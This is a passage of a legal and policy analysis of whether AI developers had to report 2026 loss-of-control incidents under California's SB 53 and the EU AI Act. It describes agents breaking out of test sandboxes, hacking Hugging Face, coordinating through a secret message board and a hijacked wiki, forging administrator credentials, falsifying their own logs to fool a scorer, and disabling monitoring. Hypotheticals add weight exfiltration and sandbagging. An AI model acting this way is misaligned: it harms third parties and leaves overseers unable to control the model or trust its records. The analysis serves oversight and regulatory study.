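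If the same model had given its own developer a fake safety check result, three of the conditions would look different. The developer would be the target of the deception, the check would be one of the developer's controls, and a false pass could lead the developer to release a dangerous model.

OpenAI disclosed six further reports of concerning behaviour in September 2026, including cases in which models acted without authorisation or evaded oversight, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI flags new concerning AI behavior, to track model misalignment regularly* (2026). Acting without authorisation doesn't have to involve deception, since an agent can exceed its permissions while its actions are logged. Evading oversight is closer to deception, but an agent can also do that by using a tool nobody monitors. For each episode, OpenAI would need to establish whether the model created a false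 impression and for whom. The disclosure doesn't show whether OpenAI considered any of the episodes reportable, because reports to Cal OES are confidential.

### The European approach

Neither EU duty has an equivalent category, because deception isn't one of the harms that make an event a serious incident. The false approval would matter only as a possible cause of one of those harms. If the agent's change disabled an alarm in a hospital product and a patient died, the company might have to report the death, and the false approval would be part of the explanation. If an engineer reversed the change before it caused any harm, neither article would require a report.

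The AI Office learns about deception mainly through risk assessment. When signatories to the Code of Practice assess loss of control, they also consider a model's tendency to deceive people or evade oversight. By the time they release a model, they must give the AI Office a model report, which describes the risks, the tests and safeguards, and why they consider the remaining risk acceptable. They must update the report if they have reason to believe this justification no longer holds, for example after a near miss. For their most capable models, they must also normally update it at least every six months.

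SB 53 exempts the results of designed deception tests from incident reporting, but they are the kind of evidence that belongs in a European model report. The AI Office might learn that a model falsified records in 3% of staged tests but not that it did so once during real use inside the company. Cal OES could receive a report of that one case without the test results that would help it judge how serious the case was, although some of those results may appear in the summaries of internal-use risk that large developers send the agency.

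An episode in ordinary use can still reach the AI Office if it undermines the developer's assessment. Suppose a signatory had justified releasing its coding model by saying that an engineer approves every sensitive change. The false approval shows that this safeguard can fail, so the signatory should revise its model report. But it first has to decide that the failure is important enough to undermine its justification, much as a Californian developer has to decide whether the risk has materially increased.

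## Did the July 2026 Hugging Face breach have to be reported?

Article 73 of the EU AI Act did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face breach. Whether Article 55 or SB 53 required a report is disputed. A California official told legislators that the breach fell below the state's threshold. Hannes Bastians and Herbosch argue that the EU AI Act did require a report.

### The breach

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models can find and exploit software flaws. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks. It ran the agents in sandboxes.

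According to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report, agents based on two models took part in the breach. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company also offers commercially with its usual safeguards. The other, an internal research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, drove most of the attack. The company had trained it to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents.

On 8 July, agents got onto the internet through a flaw in an internal service that supplied them with software. They guessed that Hugging Face might store material about their test, and they found Hugging Face users' login credentials on the open internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they used these credentials and weaknesses in Hugging Face's systems to break in. They ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets on the platform, gained administrator-level access to part of its infrastructure and downloaded four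 private code repositories. They also used an account at a second, unnamed company and a customer's program running at Modal, a cloud provider, as staging posts.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down on its own, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. It announced the breach on 16 July and attributed it to an autonomous AI agent. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data.

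On 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems. The next day, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside the company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials because of the attack. OpenAI publicly disclosed its role on 21 July.

### What the August reports added

At the Black Hat security conference on 5 August, OpenAI revealed that the agents had used a secret message board to coordinate. On 26 August it published its 37-page technical report. METR and Redwood Research, another AI research group, published a 91-page analysis the same day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

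OpenAI's report traced the behaviour back to May, when agents in training runs started leaving notes for one another in the internal software service. By 26 May, some had used a flaw in the service to reach the internet. Around the same time, an internal team noticed the notes and the forbidden internet access.

More warnings followed. On 27 June, a security tool detected suspicious activity, which staff traced to agents in an ExploitGym test, but the on-call staff decided that the test could continue. On 5 July, after the agents' activity had knocked out the software service, responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline and blocked the known flaws. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, and agents got out again the next day. The company acknowledged that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

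*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) concentrated on 7 to 13 July and didn't assess OpenAI's safeguards or its response. The investigators found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of errors in the test. They looked for ways to fool the program that scored them, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked. Some also falsified their own activity logs to show a different command from the one they ran. The investigators found clear evidence of this in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or roughly 7%. All the cases they saw were small tests of the technique, but they couldn't rule out having missed subtler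 ones.

### California's answer

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. The agency later told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". In these quoted remarks, neither Snow nor the agency said which condition for reporting the breach failed to meet.

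The most detailed public explanation comes from Arnold and Llerena, writing for LawAI, a legal research organisation. They quickly dismissed the three categories based on harm because nobody had died or been physically injured and the financial damage was limited. That left the category based on deception, whose conditions they discussed under three headings.

The first was deceptive techniques. The agents bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen information, which could count as deceiving the company. But they might simply have used every means they could find to solve the task. In July, the public didn't know whether they had tried to hide what they were doing.

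Arnold and Llerena thought the breach arguably fell outside the exception for evaluations. ExploitGym was supposed to elicit hacking against a specific target in a controlled environment, and as far as they knew, nobody had designed it to elicit an attack on a real company. SB 53 exempts only tests designed to elicit deception, so KQED overstated the exception when it reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

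The condition they doubted most was catastrophic risk, because they considered the breach too far removed from a disaster on the scale the law describes. They concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report, but they considered all of these conditions uncertain.

### What the falsified logs change

Arnold and Llerena wrote their analysis in July, and Snow testified 16 days before the investigators published their findings. One of the questions Arnold and Llerena left open was whether the agents had tried to hide their actions, and the falsified logs show that at least some did.

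It is harder to show that the agents tried to hide what they did from OpenAI. In every case that Wijk and colleagues saw, the agents' written reasoning about falsifying transcripts concerned the automated scorer and "not humans". The agents didn't seem interested in disguising that reasoning, and the steps they took to set up the false entries remained visible in the transcripts. OpenAI could therefore argue that the agents were cheating on a test and did not intend to escape supervision.

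But the scorer was OpenAI's own tool, and the agents believed that, besides marking their answers, it would read their transcripts and disqualify them if they hadn't solved the task in the permitted way. Checking for broken rules is a form of monitoring, even if a program does it.

The agents were trying to deceive a monitor whose existence they had wrongly inferred from a research paper about the test. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI's version of ExploitGym never examined how an agent had obtained its answer. If SB 53 covers failed attempts, as its wording suggests, it may cover this one too. But a court might hesitate to find that a model had subverted "the controls or monitoring" of its developer when the developer wasn't using that kind of monitoring.

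The transcripts were real, however, and the investigators needed them to reconstruct the attack. If agents had used the technique more widely, OpenAI could have lost its record of what they did. The falsification would therefore be relevant to monitoring regardless of the agents' motive, although a company could reply that the purpose of the deception matters under SB 53.

The forged credentials described in OpenAI's report are stronger evidence. Agents several times forged administrator credentials for the internal software service, which accepted them as genuine. The agents used a false claim of authority to get past one of OpenAI's access controls. This argument doesn't depend on the scorer or on the agents' beliefs about it.

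OpenAI's best reply would be that forging credentials is ordinary hacking, which ExploitGym was designed to elicit. But the test gave each agent a specific piece of software to attack, and OpenAI's own infrastructure wasn't a permitted target. The exception would fit more easily if the company had written a test plan that included attacks on its internal services.

The August reports also strengthen the argument about catastrophic risk. SB 53's definition includes cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, and these agents attacked another company for three days before anyone at OpenAI knew. In under 13 hours, they went from running code on a single worker to having administrative access across several groups of Hugging Face's servers. Many joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their task.

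Whether this demonstrates a *material increase* in risk depends on what OpenAI had assumed before. It had designed its test assuming that agents in separate sandboxes couldn't communicate. If its risk assessment relied on the same assumption, the breach showed that the assessment understated the risk. OpenAI also stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July, which suggests that it had learned something new about the model's dangers.

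There are also good arguments that this condition was not met. The agents were running without the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products, and the company says those safeguards would have identified the attack as unsafe. The agents were also looking for clues about a test, and nothing they did came close to harming 50 people. The case for a duty to report is much stronger than it was in July, but OpenAI could still win on this condition alone.

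Cal OES has given no public sign of changing its mind. Mission Local's article, which appeared after the August reports and mentions the falsified logs, includes a later statement from the agency but no reassessment. SB 53 doesn't make every cybersecurity incident reportable, but a cyberattack on one company can also be a deception of another, and only the deception matters for this category.

The agency's opinion also doesn't settle the legal question, because enforcement is up to the attorney general, who announced an investigation of the breach before California sued OpenAI in November.

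### Why Article 73 does not apply

The breach took place in July 2026, before the Article 73 rules took effect. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template* gives August 2026 as their start date, and the Omnibus has since delayed their practical effect until at least December 2027.

The same breach would fall outside the article even in 2029, because agents that practise hacking in a laboratory don't have a high-risk use and aren't safety components of a regulated product.

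Hugging Face had no duty as a deployer either. It was the victim of the agents and had never used them in its own work.

### Did Article 55 apply?

Article 55 already applied at the time of the breach. Bastians and Herbosch doubt that it will cover future incidents as it covered this one, so regulators may not be able to rely on it.

The involvement of GPT-5.6 Sol supports a duty to report. Agents based on it played a smaller part, but they still broke the rules in important ways. One ran code on a Hugging Face worker and obtained temporary credentials. Another took a few rows from a private dataset and put them in a public one. If OpenAI had already placed GPT-5.6 Sol on the EU market by 11 July, it can't easily claim that the model was still in pre-market testing. Running these agents with fewer safeguards than the commercial version doesn't make them a different model.

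The research model is a harder case because OpenAI didn't plan to sell it. The Act's exclusion for models developed solely for scientific research might therefore apply, as well as the one for testing before release. The Commission could argue that training a model to be more persistent and collaborative is also product development. Its argument would be stronger if the research model came from the same original training run as a model already on the market.

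Other lawyers think the Act's research exemption puts testing outside its scope, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that there was no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to models still in testing. He said this was because the Act is product legislation built around placing things on the market.

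Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could enforce the Act "starting from the testing phase" if a provider suffers a loss of control that affects the EU's internal market, including through a cyberattack, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*. That condition isn't in the text of Article 55, which instead requires providers to report serious incidents.

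That requirement creates a second difficulty because the breach didn't kill or injure anyone, and there is no evidence that it irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure. Of the remaining kinds of harm, the most likely to apply is an infringement of rules that protect fundamental rights. The agents took credentials belonging to Hugging Face users and copied private data, some of it to public pages. If this exposed personal information about people in the EU, it may have infringed data-protection law.

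However, the private files OpenAI identifies in its report include cybersecurity test material and model evaluation datasets, which may contain little or no personal information. OpenAI could also cite the Commission's draft guidance on Article 73, which would limit the rights category to large-scale interference.

Serious harm to property is another possible ground for reporting. The agents altered some of Hugging Face's systems and copied its code, but the company still has the original. The cost of replacing credentials and securing the servers is more clearly a financial loss than damage to property.

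The Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, gives a more direct argument that the breach had to be reported. If the Code's entry on cybersecurity breaches adds to the Act's list of harms, the Hugging Face breach is a very clear example of a reportable incident. Otherwise, the AI Office still has to identify one of the harms listed in the Act.

The Commission's treatment of an earlier incident suggests that it favours a broad duty to report. According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a report that the Act required about a test incident in May. If that incident had to be reported, the July breach probably did too.

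Several of these arguments might not apply to a future case. Suppose that in 2027 a developer that hasn't signed the Code is testing a model from an entirely new training run. The model breaks into another company's server, reads technical files that contain no personal data and damages nothing. The model would be unreleased, the developer would have made no commitment to report cyberattacks, and there would probably be no serious incident, even though the developer could have lost control of its model as completely as OpenAI did.

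### Telling the Commission

On Friday 31 July, Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had each told them about their incidents before the public learned of them, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Hugging Face had already announced its breach on 16 July, so the officials must have meant that OpenAI told them about its role in the breach before that role became public. OpenAI found the connection on 20 July and published it on 21 July, so it probably told the Commission on one of those two days.

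This was fast enough for any of the European deadlines. It is less clear whether the briefing counted as a report under Article 55. The article doesn't prescribe a form, so a conversation or an email could contain the "relevant information" it requires. The Code has stricter requirements for what an initial report must contain.

The officials described bilateral contact and didn't call it a formal incident report. They said they expected more information and would consider a formal follow-up. By October, the Commission was investigating both companies, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Constantin, citing the same report, adds that the AI Office had found the companies' voluntary documents insufficient and had sent formal requests for information.

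A company can therefore inform a regulator promptly without settling whether it had to. This may suit both sides at first, because the company avoids admitting that the Act applies to its tests and the regulator gets the information. But it leaves the legal question open, so the next company may decide not to report.

### When would the reports have been due?

The table gives the reporting deadlines under SB 53 (15 days) and the Code (five days for cybersecurity breaches), counted from each date on which OpenAI could have discovered a reportable event, assuming there was one.

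| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI learned | SB 53 deadline | Code deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May (approximate) | An internal team saw agents exchanging notes and reaching the internet | 10 June | 31 May |
| 27 June | Staff traced suspicious network activity to test agents | 12 July | 2 July |
| 5 July | Responders found an administrator-level compromise of the software service | 20 July | 10 July |
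| 19 July | An alert revealed unexpected agent activity in OpenAI's systems | 3 August | 24 July |
| 20 July | Evidence linked the agents to Hugging Face | 4 August | 25 July |

For the break-in at Hugging Face, the reporting deadlines under both laws most plausibly run from 20 July. OpenAI knew on 19 July that agents had misbehaved inside its own systems, but it didn't yet know about their role in the attack. The break-in hadn't happened yet on any of the three earlier dates.

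The briefing to the Commission came before the Code's deadline of 25 July. If it counted as the initial report and took place on 21 July, OpenAI had until 18 August to send an intermediate report. Its public technical report came eight days after that deadline, so OpenAI would have had to update the AI Office separately. The public disclosure on 21 July wouldn't have satisfied SB 53, which requires a report to Cal OES.

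The discovery date could be later for SB 53's deception category. On 20 July, OpenAI might have known that its agents had attacked Hugging Face without knowing that they had falsified their logs. Wijk and colleagues first worked at the company from 29 to 31 July. If OpenAI learned about the falsification by the end of that visit, a report would have been due by 15 August. If it learned only when they published their findings on 26 August, the deadline would have been 10 September. The forged credentials suggest an earlier discovery date, because on 20 July responders were already removing administrator accounts that the agents had created.

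The dates in May, June and early July matter only if the earlier events were reportable in their own right. Some of the May activity took place in training runs, which makes SB 53's exception for evaluations harder to invoke. But the agents were mostly looking for files they needed, and OpenAI could reasonably have doubted that this demonstrated a materially increased risk of catastrophe. The internal team might also have recognized a breach of OpenAI's rules without considering it a serious cybersecurity breach under the Code.

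By 27 June the argument for reporting was stronger, because responders had found agents using an internal service to communicate and move through the network. A report would have been due under the Code on 2 July, nine days before the break-in at Hugging Face began, and under SB 53 on 12 July, while the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems.

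## What have developers reported in practice, and how did authorities learn of the rest?

Apart from the Hugging Face breach, authorities have publicly confirmed receiving a formal report on at most one incident from 2026. That possible incident is the takeover of a German wiki by OpenAI's agents, but news outlets disagree about whether the report concerned it. Authorities learned of other incidents through company briefings, public announcements, outside researchers and, in California, the attorney general's investigation.

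A company can tell others about an incident in several ways:

- A formal report is a document that the company files as an incident report with the authority named in the law, such as the AI Office or Cal OES.
- An informal notice is any other message to an authority, such as a phone call or a briefing. It might still satisfy Article 55.
- A public disclosure is a blog post, technical report or press statement. Publishing one doesn't replace a report to the authority.

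The table shows what is publicly known as of 17 November 2026. SB 53 keeps reports to Cal OES confidential, so a company listed as "none known" may still have filed one.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who found it | Formal report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 May to 2 July | OpenAI agents used a German wiki as a message board | Outside researchers made it public; OpenAI may have known earlier | Commission confirmed receiving one, but accounts conflict on whether it covered the wiki |
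| May | OpenAI agents targeted the RubyGems software registry | Outside researchers | None filed with the AI Office as of 18 September |
| June | OpenAI models allegedly accessed non-public data on Australian government websites | Unclear | None known |
| Disclosed 30 July | Anthropic models broke into three organisations | Anthropic | None known; informal notice to the Commission |
| Disclosed by September | Meta's AI gained unauthorised access to outside systems | Meta | None known |
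| 20 September | An OpenAI agent allegedly left its sandbox and used an outside chatbot | OpenAI | None known |
| Disclosed early October | OpenAI found that agents in internal use could disable monitoring | OpenAI | None known |

### Anthropic and Meta

Anthropic found its three breaches by searching its own records. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* reports that the company reviewed more than 140,000 test runs, apparently because of the incident at Hugging Face. The tests should have had no internet access, but a configuration error left a connection open. Claude models then reached the live systems of three organisations through weak passwords and access points that required no login.

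The European Commission heard about this before Anthropic announced it publicly on 30 July, according to CNA's *EU says necessary to monitor high risk AI systems*. If Anthropic began its review after OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July, it told the Commission within nine days of starting. That is fast for a search of this size, but Anthropic may still have missed the Code of Practice's five-day limit for reporting cybersecurity breaches, depending on when it identified the first breach.

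Much less is public about Meta. NPR reports that the company has said its AI systems also hacked into places they shouldn't have. Mission Local describes both companies' cases as unauthorised access to other organisations' production systems, the live systems that serve their users. It concludes that SB 53 didn't cover these cases, most likely because nobody was hurt and breaking into another company doesn't by itself deceive the model's developer.

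### The German wiki

DseWiki was a dormant German website for software developers. Between 11 May and 2 July, thousands of agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used it to store results, exchange links and answers, and leave tips for later agents. Some also tried to get around their own restrictions and exploit the site's security flaws. Four researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, according to *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI*, an article by the Spanish news agency EFE on Swissinfo.

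OpenAI confirmed the episode on 5 September. Outside researchers had found it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, which also cites Reuters as having established that OpenAI's leadership knew weeks before the company said anything. OpenAI may therefore have known first and left it to others to make the episode public.

Asked about the wiki on 7 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed that the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI. EFE and The Next Web took him to mean a report about the wiki. But on 18 September, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026) stated that OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face breach, not the wiki.

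Regnier's quoted words allow either reading because he didn't name the incident the report covered. Interfax-Ukraine has him saying "in this case" just before he mentions the report, which suggests he meant the wiki. Euractiv wrote later and had been asking the Commission which incidents OpenAI had reported, so it may have cleared up a misunderstanding. However, it quotes a spokesperson confirming only that the RubyGems report was missing. A report on the wiki probably exists, but all the accounts supporting this rely on one short answer at one briefing.

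Regnier also declined to say when the report arrived. If OpenAI's leadership knew about the wiki in early August and the company filed in September, it would have missed the Code's five-day limit, assuming the limit applied. The Next Web points out that nobody has shown the agents stole anything or caused measurable harm, so there may have been no fixed deadline.

OpenAI may have had no duty to report. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, a blog post from a training company, argues that a dormant wiki full of agents' messages is hard to fit into the Act's definition of a serious incident. He adds that the Code's list of possible monitoring methods includes watching public forums and software repositories. Such monitoring could have revealed the agents' posts early, but the Code lets signatories choose which methods to use.

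### RubyGems

RubyGems is an online registry from which programmers download code written in the Ruby language. On 11 September, independent researchers published evidence that OpenAI agents had targeted it in May and looked for ways to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it couldn't confirm that they had tried to exploit anything.

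A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had filed no formal report. Soares was probably referring to the same case when he wrote that the Act had required a report on a test incident in May and that none was filed. Euractiv, however, notes that the law isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report.

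Whether OpenAI had to report the incident depends partly on disputed facts. If OpenAI is right, the agents didn't break into anything and there was probably nothing to report. If the researchers are right, the agents attempted a cyberattack, and the Code's five-day tier mentions cyberattacks. Even then, OpenAI could argue that the Code can't require a report unless one of the harms listed in the Act occurred.

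Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may interpret "serious incident" narrowly, since it reported only the most serious known case. That explanation is plausible if OpenAI never reported the wiki case. If it did, it was willing to report doubtful cases, because harm is at least as hard to identify there as in the RubyGems case. The lack of a RubyGems report would then need another explanation, perhaps that OpenAI had not confirmed the researchers' claims.

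### What OpenAI disclosed later

After the wiki became public, OpenAI said that it was working with dozens of regulators around the world and that the industry had no established standard for disclosing such behaviour, according to PYMNTS. On 16 September, OpenAI published a framework for disclosing incidents, in which it promised to lean towards transparency "even when significance is uncertain". In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025) had looked for information about a serious-incident reporting framework at OpenAI and found none.

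A company's framework can set a lower threshold for such disclosures than the law sets for reports. But the framework is company policy, so a regulator can't treat a breach of it as a breach of Article 55.

California alleges that four days later, on 20 September, an agent based on an internal research model escaped its sandbox during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot (IBTimes UK, *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*). OpenAI's monitoring detected the agent within minutes, but nothing stopped the run automatically, and it continued for another two hours until human reviewers stepped in.

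In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally were able to disable monitoring and suppress its alerts, according to Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), an Associated Press article. This may be the closest published case to SB 53's deception category. The law protects monitoring, and its exception for evaluations may not apply because the agents were in internal use. OpenAI would still have to establish whether the agents did this or were only able to, whether they deceived anyone, and whether the discovery demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk.

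The Australian case is known mainly from California's allegations. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports the state's claim that OpenAI models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* mentions foreign government databases with sensitive health information, which may be the same systems.

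Unauthorised access to health records can be a serious privacy violation without meeting either law's threshold. Under SB 53, it isn't a bodily injury. Under the AI Act, it would have to breach EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, and EU data-protection law may not apply to an Australian authority's records about Australians. OpenAI said in October that it had notified affected organisations, but a message to the owner of a hacked website is a notice to a victim rather than a report to a regulator, even if the owner is a government.

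### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. A Reuters article in Hindustan Times, *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*, calls it the first lawsuit by a state over the cyberattacks.

According to the lawsuit, OpenAI admitted more than 80 losses of control to the attorney general's office but had publicly reported 27 by then. That leaves more than 50 that the company hadn't disclosed to the public. No court has tested these allegations.

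The numbers are also hard to interpret. Some incidents may not be attacks, since an agent can leave its sandbox without attacking anyone. IBTimes UK stresses that OpenAI itself reported the 80 cases to the state and that nobody has separately confirmed 80 cyberattacks. The count also depends on how OpenAI divided events into incidents. The wiki episode involved more than 3,000 agents over seven weeks and could count as one incident or many. If the longer list includes minor events that OpenAI left out of its public count, the gap between the two counts is weaker evidence of concealment than it first appears.

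The state makes two legal claims. The first is that OpenAI violated the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, by misleading the public about the safety of its testing and letting agents access other organisations' systems without permission. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports an allegation that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of earlier escapes while assuring the public that it tested under strict controls. The second claim is public nuisance, which concerns harm to a community or a considerable number of people. Bonta argues that OpenAI's testing put public safety at risk.

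The two claims let Bonta challenge OpenAI's testing without first proving that any incident was a critical safety incident. As these news reports describe them, neither claim is based on a failure to file a report under SB 53. The state could in principle use a violation of SB 53 to show an "unlawful" practice, but Cal OES had already said that the Hugging Face breach fell below the law's threshold.

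The state wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, less than the $1 million maximum for a single violation of SB 53. But the court could also count misleading statements as violations, so the total could be much higher.

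OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and said it had worked constructively with Bonta's office. The state accuses the company of stonewalling its investigation and discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. Other companies' incidents support Pusateri's point that the problem is common, but they are not evidence against the allegation that OpenAI misled the public about its own tests.

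### Information requests and investigations

An authority that doesn't receive a report can demand information. On 29 August, the AI Office sent its first formal requests to providers of general-purpose models, according to Mondaq (2026). In one set, it asked more than 30 companies about copyright and summaries of training data. In the other, it asked providers of some of the most advanced models about safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring. The widely reported figure of 30 companies refers to the first set, so it isn't the number questioned about loss of control.

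Constantin reports that the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said on 9 October that the safety questions include whether models run in environments they can't break out of. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, each request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required and the deadline. A provider that ignores a request, or gives an incorrect or misleading answer, risks the same maximum fine as one that breaches Article 55. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can do its own evaluation of the model and require corrective measures.

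These requests let the AI Office avoid part of the dispute over what counts as a serious incident. It can ask for the information it needs to check compliance with Article 55, which covers risk assessment and cybersecurity as well as incident reporting, without first proving that a particular sandbox escape was reportable. A company could still argue that a model in early testing falls outside the Act.

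According to Hardwareluxx, the investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic that Euronews reported in October had not led to a finding of a breach or a sanction. On 11 September, Regnier warned that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, considers it new for the Commission to publicly raise the possibility of a recall over specific incidents.

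The size of the AI Office's staff may limit how much it can investigate. The Next Web reported in August that the unit exercising the office's new enforcement powers had 36 people. Requests for information also work best when the authority already knows what to ask about, because it can't ask about a particular escape it hasn't heard of.

American authorities have used their general powers to seek information. Bonta's office served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in October. He had said in September that it was also examining Anthropic. A coalition of 15 states has demanded information from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* (2026). Members of Congress have also asked for key records, but Mission Local reports that they had little success.

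### Whistleblowers and the public

The AI Office runs an anonymous inbox for people with a professional connection to a model provider, such as engineers and contractors. According to Help Net Security, they can track their reports and answer follow-up questions without revealing who they are. An engineer could use the inbox after seeing a colleague decide not to report a sandbox escape.

People outside the company have fewer options. The AI Office's general complaints tool doesn't accept complaints about model providers' duties under Articles 53 to 55, so the researchers who found the agents on DseWiki couldn't have used it to complain that OpenAI had broken its duty to report. A firm that builds a product on someone else's model can file a signed complaint about the model provider's incident reporting, but it may never see what happens in the provider's tests.

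In California, the researchers could have reported through Cal OES's portal, although the agency doesn't have to review reports from the public. SB 53's whistleblower protection is less useful if a company discourages its staff from speaking up, as California accuses OpenAI of doing.

### How many reports have authorities received?

As of November 2026, neither Cal OES nor the AI Office appears to have published a count of the incident reports it has received. Cal OES's annual summaries don't begin until 2027. The Next Web called OpenAI's filing on the wiki the first serious incident report since the Commission gained its enforcement powers, but this is uncertain because the filing's date and subject are unclear.

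National authorities have probably received no mandatory reports under Article 73, because the EU has postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems (Wilson Sonsini, 2026).

At a hearing on 10 August, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said, "It’s unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53." She also said it was "no secret" that no frontier company had met the thresholds for an incident report when the law passed.

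Her remark isn't evidence that any company broke the law, because a developer that has had no critical safety incident complies by filing nothing. Outsiders can't distinguish such a developer from one that is hiding an incident. Cal OES may share reports with the legislature, so the committee chair's doubt suggests that she, at least, hadn't seen any. Publishing the number of reports would help, but a count of zero still wouldn't show whether companies had no incidents or had chosen not to report them.

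### Incentives to report

A developer that is unsure whether an incident is reportable has reasons not to report it. A report can lead to questions about the developer's other tests, and Hennis argues that providers have a commercial interest in interpreting the threshold narrowly. The threat of a fine is weak in borderline cases, because the authority would first have to show that the law required a report.

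The Code's assurance that a report isn't an admission of wrongdoing removes some of the risk of reporting, but it doesn't prevent a court elsewhere from considering the facts in the report. California based part of its case on OpenAI's own public disclosures, and other companies may conclude that publishing less would give a state less to use against them.

Confidentiality protects a developer's reputation more than it protects against liability, because Cal OES may share a report with state agencies that could include the attorney general's office. Developers can also warn one another privately. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. The Future of Life Institute found few details about how the companies use this agreement, and the information they share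 doesn't automatically reach a regulator.

Failing to report incidents also carries legal risks. California cites OpenAI's "lack of transparency" as a reason nobody knows the full extent of the alleged violations. The gap between 27 and 80 incidents would be much less useful to the state if OpenAI had disclosed them all. A company that reports early can also explain what it has done to fix the problem before an authority asks.

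The strongest pressure to report in 2026 was probably the risk that outsiders would find out anyway. Hindustan Times reports that AI companies often disclosed escapes weeks or months late, sometimes only after independent researchers had discovered them. Agents that post on a public wiki or contact a software registry leave traces on computers that their developer doesn't control. This pressure is much weaker when a model deceives its developer inside the company's own systems, because there may be no victim or outside researcher to notice. Authorities would then depend on the developer, or on an employee willing to tell them.

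## Which kinds of loss-of-control event would each regime capture?

Of the nine hypothetical events below, four would clearly trigger at least one of the three reporting duties, and three of those four involve harm. Three others are arguable, and two would not have to be reported to anyone.

All nine events take place in October 2028. By then, according to National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*, all the postponed rules for high-risk systems will apply. The answers assume that the laws have not changed since November 2026 and that every high-risk system went on sale after the postponed rules for it began to apply. They also assume that every developer of a frontier model has revenue above $500 million, sells in Europe and has signed the Code of Practice.

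| Event | Training compute | High-risk use | On the EU market | Place and harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A hospital's triage system overrides nurses until staff switch it off | 10^22 | Yes, triage | Yes | Spain; none |
| 2. A hiring agent changes its criteria against instructions and discriminates | 5×10^25 | Yes, hiring | Yes | France; thousands of women lose their chance of a job |
| 3. A grid agent ignores engineers and destroys a substation | 3×10^26 | Yes, critical infrastructure | Yes | Portugal; a lasting outage and €60 million in damage |
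| 4. A model openly copies its weights to an outside server | 3×10^26 | No | Yes | Netherlands; none |
| 5. A developer's internal coding agent disables a monitor and hides it | 3×10^26 | No | Only an earlier version | California; none |
| 6. A model deliberately does badly in a test of its hacking skills | 3×10^26 | No | No, new training run | California; none |
| 7. An office agent deletes a customer's database | 3×10^26 | No | Yes | Belgium; a €2 million loss |
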